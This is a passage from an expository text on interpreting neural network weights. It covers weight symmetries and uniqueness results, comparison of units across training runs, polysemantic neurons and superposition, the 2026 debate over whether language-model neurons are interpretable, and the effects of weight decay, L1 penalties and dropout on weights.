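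A ReLU unit's weights can instead be rescaled without changing the network's output. With ReLU and the original weights, the activations are 2 and 0.5, and the output is 3 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 5. Multiplying unit 1's incoming weights and bias by 10 raises its activation to 20, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 lowers that weight to 0.3. The unit still contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the output is still 5. Any positive factor c works, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). Tanh doesn't allow this rescaling because it levels off.

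Rescaling is a useful check on any measure calculated from weights. Garson's formula gives x1 60 per cent of the importance in the original ReLU network and 52 per cent in the rescaled one, although both networks produce the same outputs. The signed-product score passes the check because it is 4 for x1 and −5 for x2 in both networks. Weight images that share one colour scale fail it because unit 1 would look ten times as strong after rescaling.

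### When these are the only equivalents

Twelve tanh units have 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, and each unit can have either sign, which adds a factor of 2^12 = 4,096. The product is about 1.96 trillion sets of weights that compute the same function.

According to Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Hecht-Nielsen began the search for such symmetries in 1990. Sussmann proved in 1992 that for nearly all tanh networks with one hidden layer there are no other exact equivalents:

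If two irreducible networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of hidden units, and swaps and sign flips turn one into the other.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, define a network as irreducible if it meets three conditions:

- Every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight. Otherwise its activation is constant, and an output bias could replace it.
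- Every hidden unit has at least one nonzero outgoing weight.
- No two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

The theorem follows from the linear independence of tanh units. If no unit is constant and no two are the same or opposite, a weighted sum of their activations is constant for every input only if all the outgoing weights are zero. When two networks compute the same function, the difference between their formulas is zero for every input, so each unit in one network must cancel against a unit in the other with the same or opposite incoming weights and bias.

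The same theorem holds for sigmoid units, and the mirror-symmetry network described earlier comes close to being reducible. Its two hidden units have almost exactly opposite incoming weights, but both biases are negative. If the weights were exactly opposite and the biases were zero, the two activations would add up to 1 for every string. The output unit's sum would always be 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, so the network would classify every string as "not symmetric".

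Reducible networks have infinitely many equivalents. Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986), in *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, describe splitting a hidden unit into n identical copies and dividing its outgoing weights by n. The shares needn't be equal, so an outgoing weight of 3 could become 1 and 2, or 100 and −97. With 100 and −97, removing either copy would change the output enormously, although a single unit could replace both.

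Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure for reducing a network to a standard list of weights. The basic version, for networks with one input, merges or removes redundant units, flips the signs of the rest where needed to make their incoming weights positive, and sorts them. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their lists are the same.

Random weights almost never produce exactly redundant units, but trained networks may contain units that are nearly redundant. Networks with nearly the same outputs can also have very different weights. But Bioli and colleagues prove that, for networks of the same size, as the outputs approach those of an irreducible network, the weights must approach those of that network or an equivalent one. Their result doesn't establish how similar the outputs have to be before the weights become similar.

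The theorem also requires two networks to agree over a whole region of possible inputs, while MNIST is a finite set of images. Weights on the 65 pixels that are zero in every MNIST image could take any value without changing the network's output on those images. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extends the uniqueness result to tanh networks with more hidden layers, if the weights avoid certain special values and ratios.

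ReLU networks have more equivalents. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, each hidden unit has its own free scaling factor, in addition to the reorderings. Some equivalents involve neither:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

Both sides are 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. If x is 2, both hidden units on the left are on and both on the right are off. The identity holds because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's input leaves a linear term. Here the linear terms from the two units combine to give a constant.

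*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by reordering hidden units and rescaling their weights. In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call any other weight changes that preserve the function "hidden symmetries" and show that, for some network shapes, a substantial set of possible weights has none.

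### Two ways to compute XOR

The XOR network with an OR unit and an AND unit in effect counts the active inputs. Another network detects which input is on by itself. Its first hidden unit has incoming weights of 1 and −1, and its second has −1 and 1. Both hidden units and the output have a bias of −0.5, and both outgoing weights are 1:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 (only x1 on) | h2 (only x2 on) | h1 + h2 − 0.5 | Output |
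|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The two networks give the same four outputs, but no reordering, sign flip or rescaling of the hidden units turns weights of 1 and 1 into 1 and −1. Their hidden layers also keep different information. The counting network's activations distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (1, 0) from (0, 1), while the new network's activations distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1) but not (0, 0) from (1, 1).

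The two networks differ at (0.5, 0.5), an input between the corners. The counting network's OR unit has a sum of 0.5 and its AND unit a sum of −0.5, so it outputs 1. In the new network both sums are −0.5, so it outputs 0. The networks agree on XOR's truth table but compute different functions, so their different meanings don't conflict with the uniqueness theorem.

Training can produce both kinds of solution. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU hidden units on XOR, coding the inputs as −1 and 1. The 296 networks that reached almost zero error fell into six groups, after allowing for reordering and rescaling of the hidden units. In three groups (140 networks), the hidden units depended on the difference between the inputs, and in the other three (156 networks),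 they depended on the sum. Only the starting weights varied between runs, so chance determined which kind of solution a network learned.

The groups within each family are harder to classify. One sum-based solution has units for "at least one input on" and "both on", while another has units for "both on" and "both off". With the weights that Theiss and colleagues give for typical members, the two solutions have identical outputs everywhere in the square whose corners are the four inputs, and differ only outside it. Someone interested only in inputs from the square could treat them as the same function written in two ways, although their units would get different labels.

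### Comparing units from different random starts

The three NETtalk networks described earlier had very different weights but grouped letters and sounds in nearly the same way. This similarity is between whole hidden layers, so it doesn't show whether individual units match.

One way to check whether two networks have equivalent hidden units is to run both on the same inputs and pair the units whose activations are most alike, which *Model Merging* (2026) calls activation matching. Correlation is a convenient measure of similarity because positive rescaling doesn't change it. For tanh units, a correlation near −1 should also count as a match. Weight matching pairs units by their weights instead. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026), weight matching perfectly restored the order of the units in shuffled copies of a network. Separately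 trained networks are harder to match because there may be no correct pairing.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared separately trained image networks by matching single units and groups of units. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) summarizes their finding by saying that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not basis vectors. For example, one network might have units with activations a and b, while another has units with activations a + b and a − b. A later layer can recover the same information from either pair, but no unit in one network matches a unit in the other.

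Later work on image networks supports this. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found the best one-to-one pairing of units between networks from different random starts and measured how well the paired activations agreed. The agreement barely changed when they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. Except in the narrowest networks, agreement was higher between two untrained networks than between two trained ones, so training had made the units less alike.

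People can reorder one network's units to match another's and then average the two sets of weights, often with little loss of accuracy. Much of this success comes from wide networks tolerating noise, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the units correspond. Brown and colleagues found that averaging worked better in wider networks even without reordering, and that wider networks lost less accuracy when averaged with random weights.

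A minority of units do recur across models, at least in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, to compare five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the hidden units had close counterparts in the other models, but those that did were usually clearly interpretable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) takes this as evidence that separate training runs consistently produce some of the same circuits, or groups of connected units.

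Some matches would occur by chance in models with so many units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests for this in Pythia, another family of language models, counting two units as a match only if each is the other's closest counterpart. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded to the same inputs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number no longer grew systematically with model size. Real matches therefore exist, but a search will also turn up a few false ones.

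These models are much larger than a digit classifier with 30 hidden units, so the percentages may not carry over, but work on smaller networks has produced similar results. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received 10,000 updates of common training. Their average accuracies afterwards were 98.6 and 98.5 per cent, but their internal representations remained different. The paired networks also disagreed on 2.74 per cent of their predictions, so they were not computing the same function despite their almost equal accuracy.

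### Does this make the weights meaningless?

Weights aren't unique, since a network with 12 tanh units has trillions of equivalents. This would make the weights meaningless only if equivalent networks would get different explanations and an explanation had to hold for every network with the same function.

Equivalent networks mostly get the same explanation. When two units swap places, their labels move with them. After a sign flip, "high for vowels" becomes "low for vowels", and the outgoing weights change to match. Rescaling changes the units of measurement, like converting metres to centimetres. However, the size and sign of a single weight, such as 0.8 on one pixel, mean little without the outgoing weights and the activation function f. Redundant units and flipped ReLU units are harder to deal with, because they can change which units exist or when they are on.

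An explanation also probably doesn't have to fit every network that computes the same function. Two programs can sort a list in different ways and always produce the same result, but it still makes sense to ask how one of them works. Similarly, "this unit is on when only x1 is on" can be true of one XOR network and false of another.

A more technical version of the argument treats single units as an arbitrary choice of axes, like the directions of the grid lines on a map. This is correct for a network without the nonlinearity f. Brown and colleagues give the example of a linear network that computes VWx, which equals (VR⁻¹)(RW)x for any rotation R. Rotating the hidden activations therefore leaves the output unchanged if the outgoing weights undo the rotation, so an individual unit could stand for almost anything.

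With a nonlinear f this no longer works, because f acts on each unit separately. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that reordering the weighted sums before applying f gives the same result as reordering the activations afterwards. Rotation generally doesn't have this property. Suppose two inputs give a pair of ReLU units weighted sums of (1, −1) and (0.5, −1.5). Their activations are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives (1.41, 0) and (1.41, −0.71), and ReLU turns both into (1.41, 0). The rotated network therefore produces the same output for both inputs, whatever its outgoing weights are.

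Brown and colleagues tested this on an image network with 92 per cent accuracy. They randomly rotated the weighted sums in one layer, froze that layer and retrained the later ones, then repeated this layer by layer. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they used random, untrained layers. The units' learned directions therefore matter. But several sets of directions can work well, since training from different random starts leads to different ones. A direction can also be useful to a network without matching any concept people have a word for.

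### When two explanations are the same

Even a single network with fixed weights can have several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. For each part, they listed every way to describe its units as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 descriptions per part.

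Some of this variety probably comes from forcing graded activations into two categories. If a ReLU unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two inputs are on, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The description "counts the active inputs" covers both. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement over which part of the network matters. The number of explanations rose steeply with network size, but fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, perhaps because each unit then had more to compute. They suggest that people could accept several explanations if each predicts or helps control the network's behavior.

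In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose treating two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, "counts the active inputs" and "detects which input is on alone" are different explanations of XOR, because the network with the OR and AND units implements only the first.

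It's impossible to check every network, so the test makes variants of each one by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. It then measures how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks work the same way, a variant of the first should be no closer to the first than to the second by this measure.

They tried this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer checks whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-built solutions sort the list and two count its numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equivalence score averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so the test distinguished sorting from counting. But it compares whole sets of activations and allows linear conversions between them. Two networks could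 pass even if one has units for a and b and the other has units for a + b and a − b, so a pass doesn't justify copying individual unit labels from one network to the other.

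## Whether a hidden unit has a single meaning

Researchers who label a hidden unit, even within one network, assume that the unit stands for one thing. Encoder networks can do their task perfectly with hidden units that stand for nothing in particular.

### Eight items in three units

An encoder network has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow hidden layer. A common version has eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Exactly one input is on at a time, and the matching output should come on. There are too few hidden units to give each item its own, but three on-off units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, which is just enough:

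| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output for F can distinguish F's combination from the others with weights of 2, −2 and 2 and a bias of −3. The sum is 1 for F and −1 or less for every other item.

Each hidden unit is on for four of the eight items, so no single unit can identify an item. "One of E, F, G and H" is an accurate label for unit 1, but those four items have nothing else in common. All eight items play the same role in the task, so any assignment of the combinations to the items works equally well. There are 8! = 40,320 such assignments, or 840 if we ignore differences in the order of the units and their signs. In the family-tree network, by contrast, the relationships between people led training to group them by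 generation.

In a 1991 conference paper, Chan trained encoders of several sizes from different starting weights and plotted their hidden activations. With four items and two hidden units, the activations were always close to 0 or 1. With eight items and three units, this binary code was the most common result, but in some runs a few items moved from the corners of the cube to its edges, so at least one unit had an intermediate activation. With 16 items and four units, almost no run produced a binary code. Chan suggests that a hidden layer with more units leaves the items more freedom in where to settle.

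Chan also forced six and then eight items through only two hidden units. On a plot with one axis per unit, the items lay roughly on a circle, because each output has to separate its own item from all the others with one straight line. That is possible for every item only if none of them lies inside the shape formed by the rest.

Two hidden units could in principle encode any number of items this way, but more items would require larger outgoing weights. Suppose the circle has a radius of 0.5 and each sigmoid output should be 0.9 for its own item and at most 0.1 for the others. The two weights into each output must then have a combined length of about 30 for eight items and about 4,450 for 100 items.

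When Chan used items that each turned on several outputs, no output had to single out one item, and a network with five items put one of them in the centre. The circle also disappeared when there were extra hidden layers on both sides of the two units. So the arrangement depends on what the next layer must compute from the two units.

For eight items spaced evenly on the circle, a unit's activation is the item's position along one axis. It might be 1 for one item, 0.85 for two, 0.5 for two, 0.15 for two and 0 for the last. The question of which items turn this unit on has no clear answer, even though the network makes no mistakes.

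### Distributed, polysemantic and superposed codes

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. An individual unit may or may not have a meaning of its own. In the family-tree network, for example, each person is a pattern over six units, but one of those units clearly encodes the person's generation.

A polysemantic unit responds to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard example, a unit in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (Papers on large networks usually call hidden units neurons.) Whether things seem unrelated depends on the observer. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical unit whose activation rises when a system gets warmer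 and when two gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the unit polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, where a feature's direction is the amount that it adds to each unit's activation. According to a glossary by Neel Nanda, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes, superposition implies polysemantic units (units that respond to more than one feature), but not the reverse. For example, if two units have activations a + b and a − b, both respond to features a and b, but there is no superposition because there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. With three features and two units, at least one unit has to respond to more than one feature.

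It isn't always clear which term applies. The binary encoder represents eight items with three units, which sounds like superposition if the items are the features, but if the three binary digits are the features, each unit represents exactly one. Hinton's point about vocabulary applies here too. I don't think there is a general answer to which term is right, because the network's weights are the same under either description.

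### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which the features are known in advance, so there is no argument about what to count. The input x is a list of feature values. Each feature is usually 0 and otherwise has a value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

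W has one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it wrote it. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

|w_i|² x_i + Σ_j (w_i·w_j) x_j, summed over the other features j

The sum over the other features is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but two hidden dimensions allow only two such directions.

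With five features, the directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Take a length of 1.20 for each direction. A feature with value 1 then adds 1.447 to its own output, 0.447 to each of its two neighbours, and −1.171 to each of the other two. A bias of −0.447 exactly cancels what the neighbours receive, and ReLU turns the negative sums into 0:

| Features that are on | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
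|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, at half strength | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, at full strength, the network reproduces it perfectly. When features 1 and 3 are both on, it outputs feature 2, the only one between them, and misses both active features. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of confusion with words, in which a network might output "apple" when "dog" and "heart" are active together.

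Whether packing is worth this risk depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that every feature is either 0 or 1, all five matter equally, and each is on independently with the same probability. The alternative to the pentagon is to give two features a dimension each and output a constant for the other three. The average total squared error is then:

| Chance that a feature is on | Two features kept, three ignored | Pentagon |
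|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

Ignoring a feature adds error whenever that feature is on, while interference in the pentagon adds error only when at least two features are on at once. If features become ten times rarer, the average error from ignoring them falls about tenfold, but the average error from interference falls about a hundredfold. With these weights, the two average errors are equal when each feature is on about a quarter of the time.

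The trained networks behaved as this calculation suggests. In one experiment with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all of them were always active. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Another experiment had 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions.

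Without the ReLU at the output, the −1.171s would remain in the output as errors, and the best solution would be to keep the most important features and drop the rest.

This version of the model has no nonlinear function on its hidden layer, so its two hidden dimensions are an arbitrary choice of axes, like the hidden units of any linear network. Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with ReLU on the hidden layer. As features became sparser, its units went from representing one feature each to combining several. So superposition can produce polysemantic units, at least when the task is to store many rare features. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in networks trained on other tasks.

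### The case that most neurons have one job

For several years, many researchers thought that hidden units often had more than one meaning. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

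In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the original examples, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, the early image network that contained them. In one example, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. Cammarata also explains the neuron that responded to cats and cars as a detector for a V shape found in both, according to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

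Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. The pentagon would instead lead us to expect smaller networks to combine unrelated features, because they have less room.

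In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each, so the figure doesn't mean that 90 per cent of neurons have a single job. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the result depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as "one thing".

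Many responses that seem unrelated have a shared history. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, and it's a good explanation of how the responses came to share a neuron. But someone who sees only the trained network finds a neuron that responds to both a pair of letters and a phrase, and could reasonably say it has two meanings.

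Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its highest 3 per cent and lowest 3 per cent of activations.

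They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is better than asking whether the texts look alike because it relies less on a person's judgement of what is related. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, because a random passage seldom has anything to do with a neuron for Colorado, for example. It would be harder to tell passages that activate the neuron from similar ones that don't. A more impressive result is that new text written from the descriptions activated neurons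 more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes instead of what makes it fire. Each neuron in these models adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.

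That neuron is easy to explain from its outgoing weights but hard to explain from the texts that activate it. The 1 per cent rate applies only to outgoing weights, so many neurons could still fire for unrelated reasons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that the fact is distributed. Those neurons generally represent recognisable concepts related to the fact.

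Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. They also found that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behavior on one grammar task.

### Doubts about the evidence

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, finding how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

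In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, by a factor of between 1.4 and 6. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 7.8 per cent without an expert that is always on. Including that expert raised the share to about 18 per cent, or to 12 per cent when all the neurons were ranked together.

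These results make a full explanation of a large model look harder, since it would have to cover hundreds of thousands of active neurons for a single token. They don't show that each neuron has several meanings, which is a separate question. The evidence so far doesn't support a claim as strong as the title. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90 per cent figure in a later study.

They also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router, which chooses the experts, had already sorted the tokens. When they instead grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

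testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

*Media Monitor* repeats three researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall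 picture.

All three reacted in October, before the two November papers published detailed measurements. "Little more than a hunch" would now be a harsh description of the evidence. The measurements affect Hilton's objection less, because knowing what each unit responds to is only part of knowing how a network works. In the networks for modular addition, every unit has a simple description, but the network produces the correct answer only when many units' errors cancel. Cammarata also says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

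Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to keep part of both accounts. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more needed, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. One piece of evidence is that a method for decomposing weights found fewer active parts than there were neurons. Linsefors's view fits the model of Elhage and colleagues better than it may seem, because the hidden layer in their basic version has no nonlinear f and so resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

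### A digit classifier with 30 hidden units

All the 2026 measurements come from networks far larger than a digit classifier with 30 hidden units. Even the smallest of the 23 language models has roughly 37,000 neurons. I would be cautious about applying either side's results to the small network, because it lacks several of the conditions under which they were obtained.

Superposition helps only if there are more useful features than units and most of the features are absent most of the time. The obvious features of digits are common. A closed loop, for example, occurs in most 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s, or about 40 per cent of images, which is above the break-even point for the pentagon. Each of the ten digit classes is present in about 10 per cent of images and no two occur together, which is ideal for superposition, but 30 units are more than enough to represent ten classes without it. With only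 two hidden units, the ten digits might well be arranged in something like Chan's circle.

Linsefors points out that a network with spare room doesn't need superposition. It's hard to say whether 30 units leave any spare room. Much wider networks make fewer errors on MNIST, so the small network probably lacks room for something, perhaps for rare ways of writing a digit, such as a 7 with a bar through it. The network might represent several of these sparse features in one unit or, as Cammarata's smaller image networks would suggest, use coarser units that each cover a family of similar shapes. The loose blobs in weight images are compatible with both possibilities.

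The finding that strong activations matter most is also unlikely to carry over unchanged. If each of 30 units mattered only in the top and bottom 3 per cent of its activations, an image would have on average 1.8 units in those ranges. If the units were independent, about 16 per cent of images would have none, and the network would have to give all of those images nearly the same scores. Since it classifies about 95 per cent of images correctly, moderate activations probably matter too.

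The units also differ. A neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU, so it can easily stay near zero on most tokens. A sigmoid unit in the textbook's digit network has an activation of 0.5 when its sum is zero, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for staying near zero. People also have words for what many language neurons respond to, such as Colorado or the Titanic, because the inputs are words, but they have far fewer words for combinations of pixels.

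Someone could run the sparsity test on the small network in an afternoon. For each test image, they would keep the few activations furthest from their averages, replace the rest with those averages, and count the errors. If three units per image were enough to keep errors low, it would make sense to look for a specialized job for each unit. If nearly all 30 were needed, each unit could still have a single meaning, as it would in a code where each unit encodes the answer to a different yes-or-no question about the digit. But a person would have to find 30 questions whose answers the activations encode, and the eight-item encoder shows that the best description of a unit may be just a list of the inputs that turn it on.

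## Making weights easier to read

Researchers can try to make a network's weights easier to read by changing the training, changing the architecture, or splitting the weights of a finished network into simpler parts. Changing the training or the architecture produces a different network, and its weights may be clear without explaining anything about the original network.

### Penalties on large weights

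Weight decay, which Hinton used on the family-tree network, adds a penalty to the training error:

total = error + ½λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ is a small positive number. Gradient descent then gives

change in w = −η × (slope of the error) − ηλw

The last term shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step. If a pixel is white in every image, nothing else changes its weight. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, such a weight loses a ten-thousandth of its size per step. Over the 150,000 steps of the textbook's program, it falls to less than a millionth of its starting value, and the speckles at the border disappear.

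Decay also removes differences between weights that the data don't support. Suppose two pixels always have equal values, and the task requires their weights to add up to 2. Without decay, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 1.2 and 0.8, while −0.2 and 0.3 end at 0.75 and 1.25. With a little decay, both weights end near 1 in either run.

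Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, derive the general result for a linear unit whose training examples some ideal set of weights would fit exactly. For input patterns that vary independently of each other in the training data,

learned weight = A / (A + λ) × ideal weight

where A measures how strongly the pattern occurs in the training examples. If A is 99 times λ, the unit keeps 99 per cent of the ideal weight. If A equals λ it keeps half, and if the pattern never occurs it keeps nothing.

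Weight decay needn't reduce accuracy. When the training targets contain random errors, Krogh and Hertz show that the best λ is the variance of those errors divided by the average squared ideal weight. They also trained networks with 40 hidden units on 400 to 5,000 words of the NETtalk data and tested them on 1,000 other words. Weight decay clearly reduced the squared error and, to a lesser extent, the share of wrong sounds. For networks with hidden layers, their argument holds only near a solution, and they acknowledge that they can't prove in general that the smallest weights are best.

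In a ReLU network, weight decay also pushes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights towards equal length. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged but changes the penalty. If the incoming weights have a length of 10 and the outgoing weights a length of 0.4, their squares add up to 100.16. Rescaling both to a length of 2 reduces this to 8. Decay does not remove weights that cancel noise, however, because removing them would raise the error.

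### Zeros and missing units

Weight decay makes many weights small but few exactly zero. An L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, does produce zeros. The pull of weight decay is λw, which fades as the weight gets smaller, whereas the pull of an L1 penalty is λ however small the weight is. For a single weight with error ½(w − w₀)², and λ = 0.5, the results are:

| Best weight with no penalty (w₀) | With weight decay | With an L1 penalty |
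|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |

The L1 penalty moves each weight towards zero by 0.5 and stops there if it arrives. (Plain gradient descent tends to step back and forth across zero, so programs usually set a weight to zero when a step would cross it.)

An L1 penalty leaves fewer pixels to explain, but the resulting pictures can mislead. Suppose that pixel 2 always has 0.9 times the value of pixel 1, and that the task requires w1 + 0.9·w2 = 2. Weight decay favours weights of about 1.10 and 0.99, which show that the network could use either pixel. An L1 penalty favours 2 and 0, and someone who saw only those weights might conclude that pixel 2 was uninformative.

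Dropout removes a random half of the hidden units for each training example and doubles the activations of the rest, so that the average input to the next layer stays the same. In 2014 Nitish Srivastava and colleagues compared weight images from two networks with 256 ReLU units that learned to reproduce MNIST digits, one trained with dropout and one without. Many of the images from the dropout network showed spots, strokes and edges, while few from the other had a recognizable structure. Both networks reproduced digits about equally well. Srivastava and colleagues explained that a unit can't rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes if those units are often missing.

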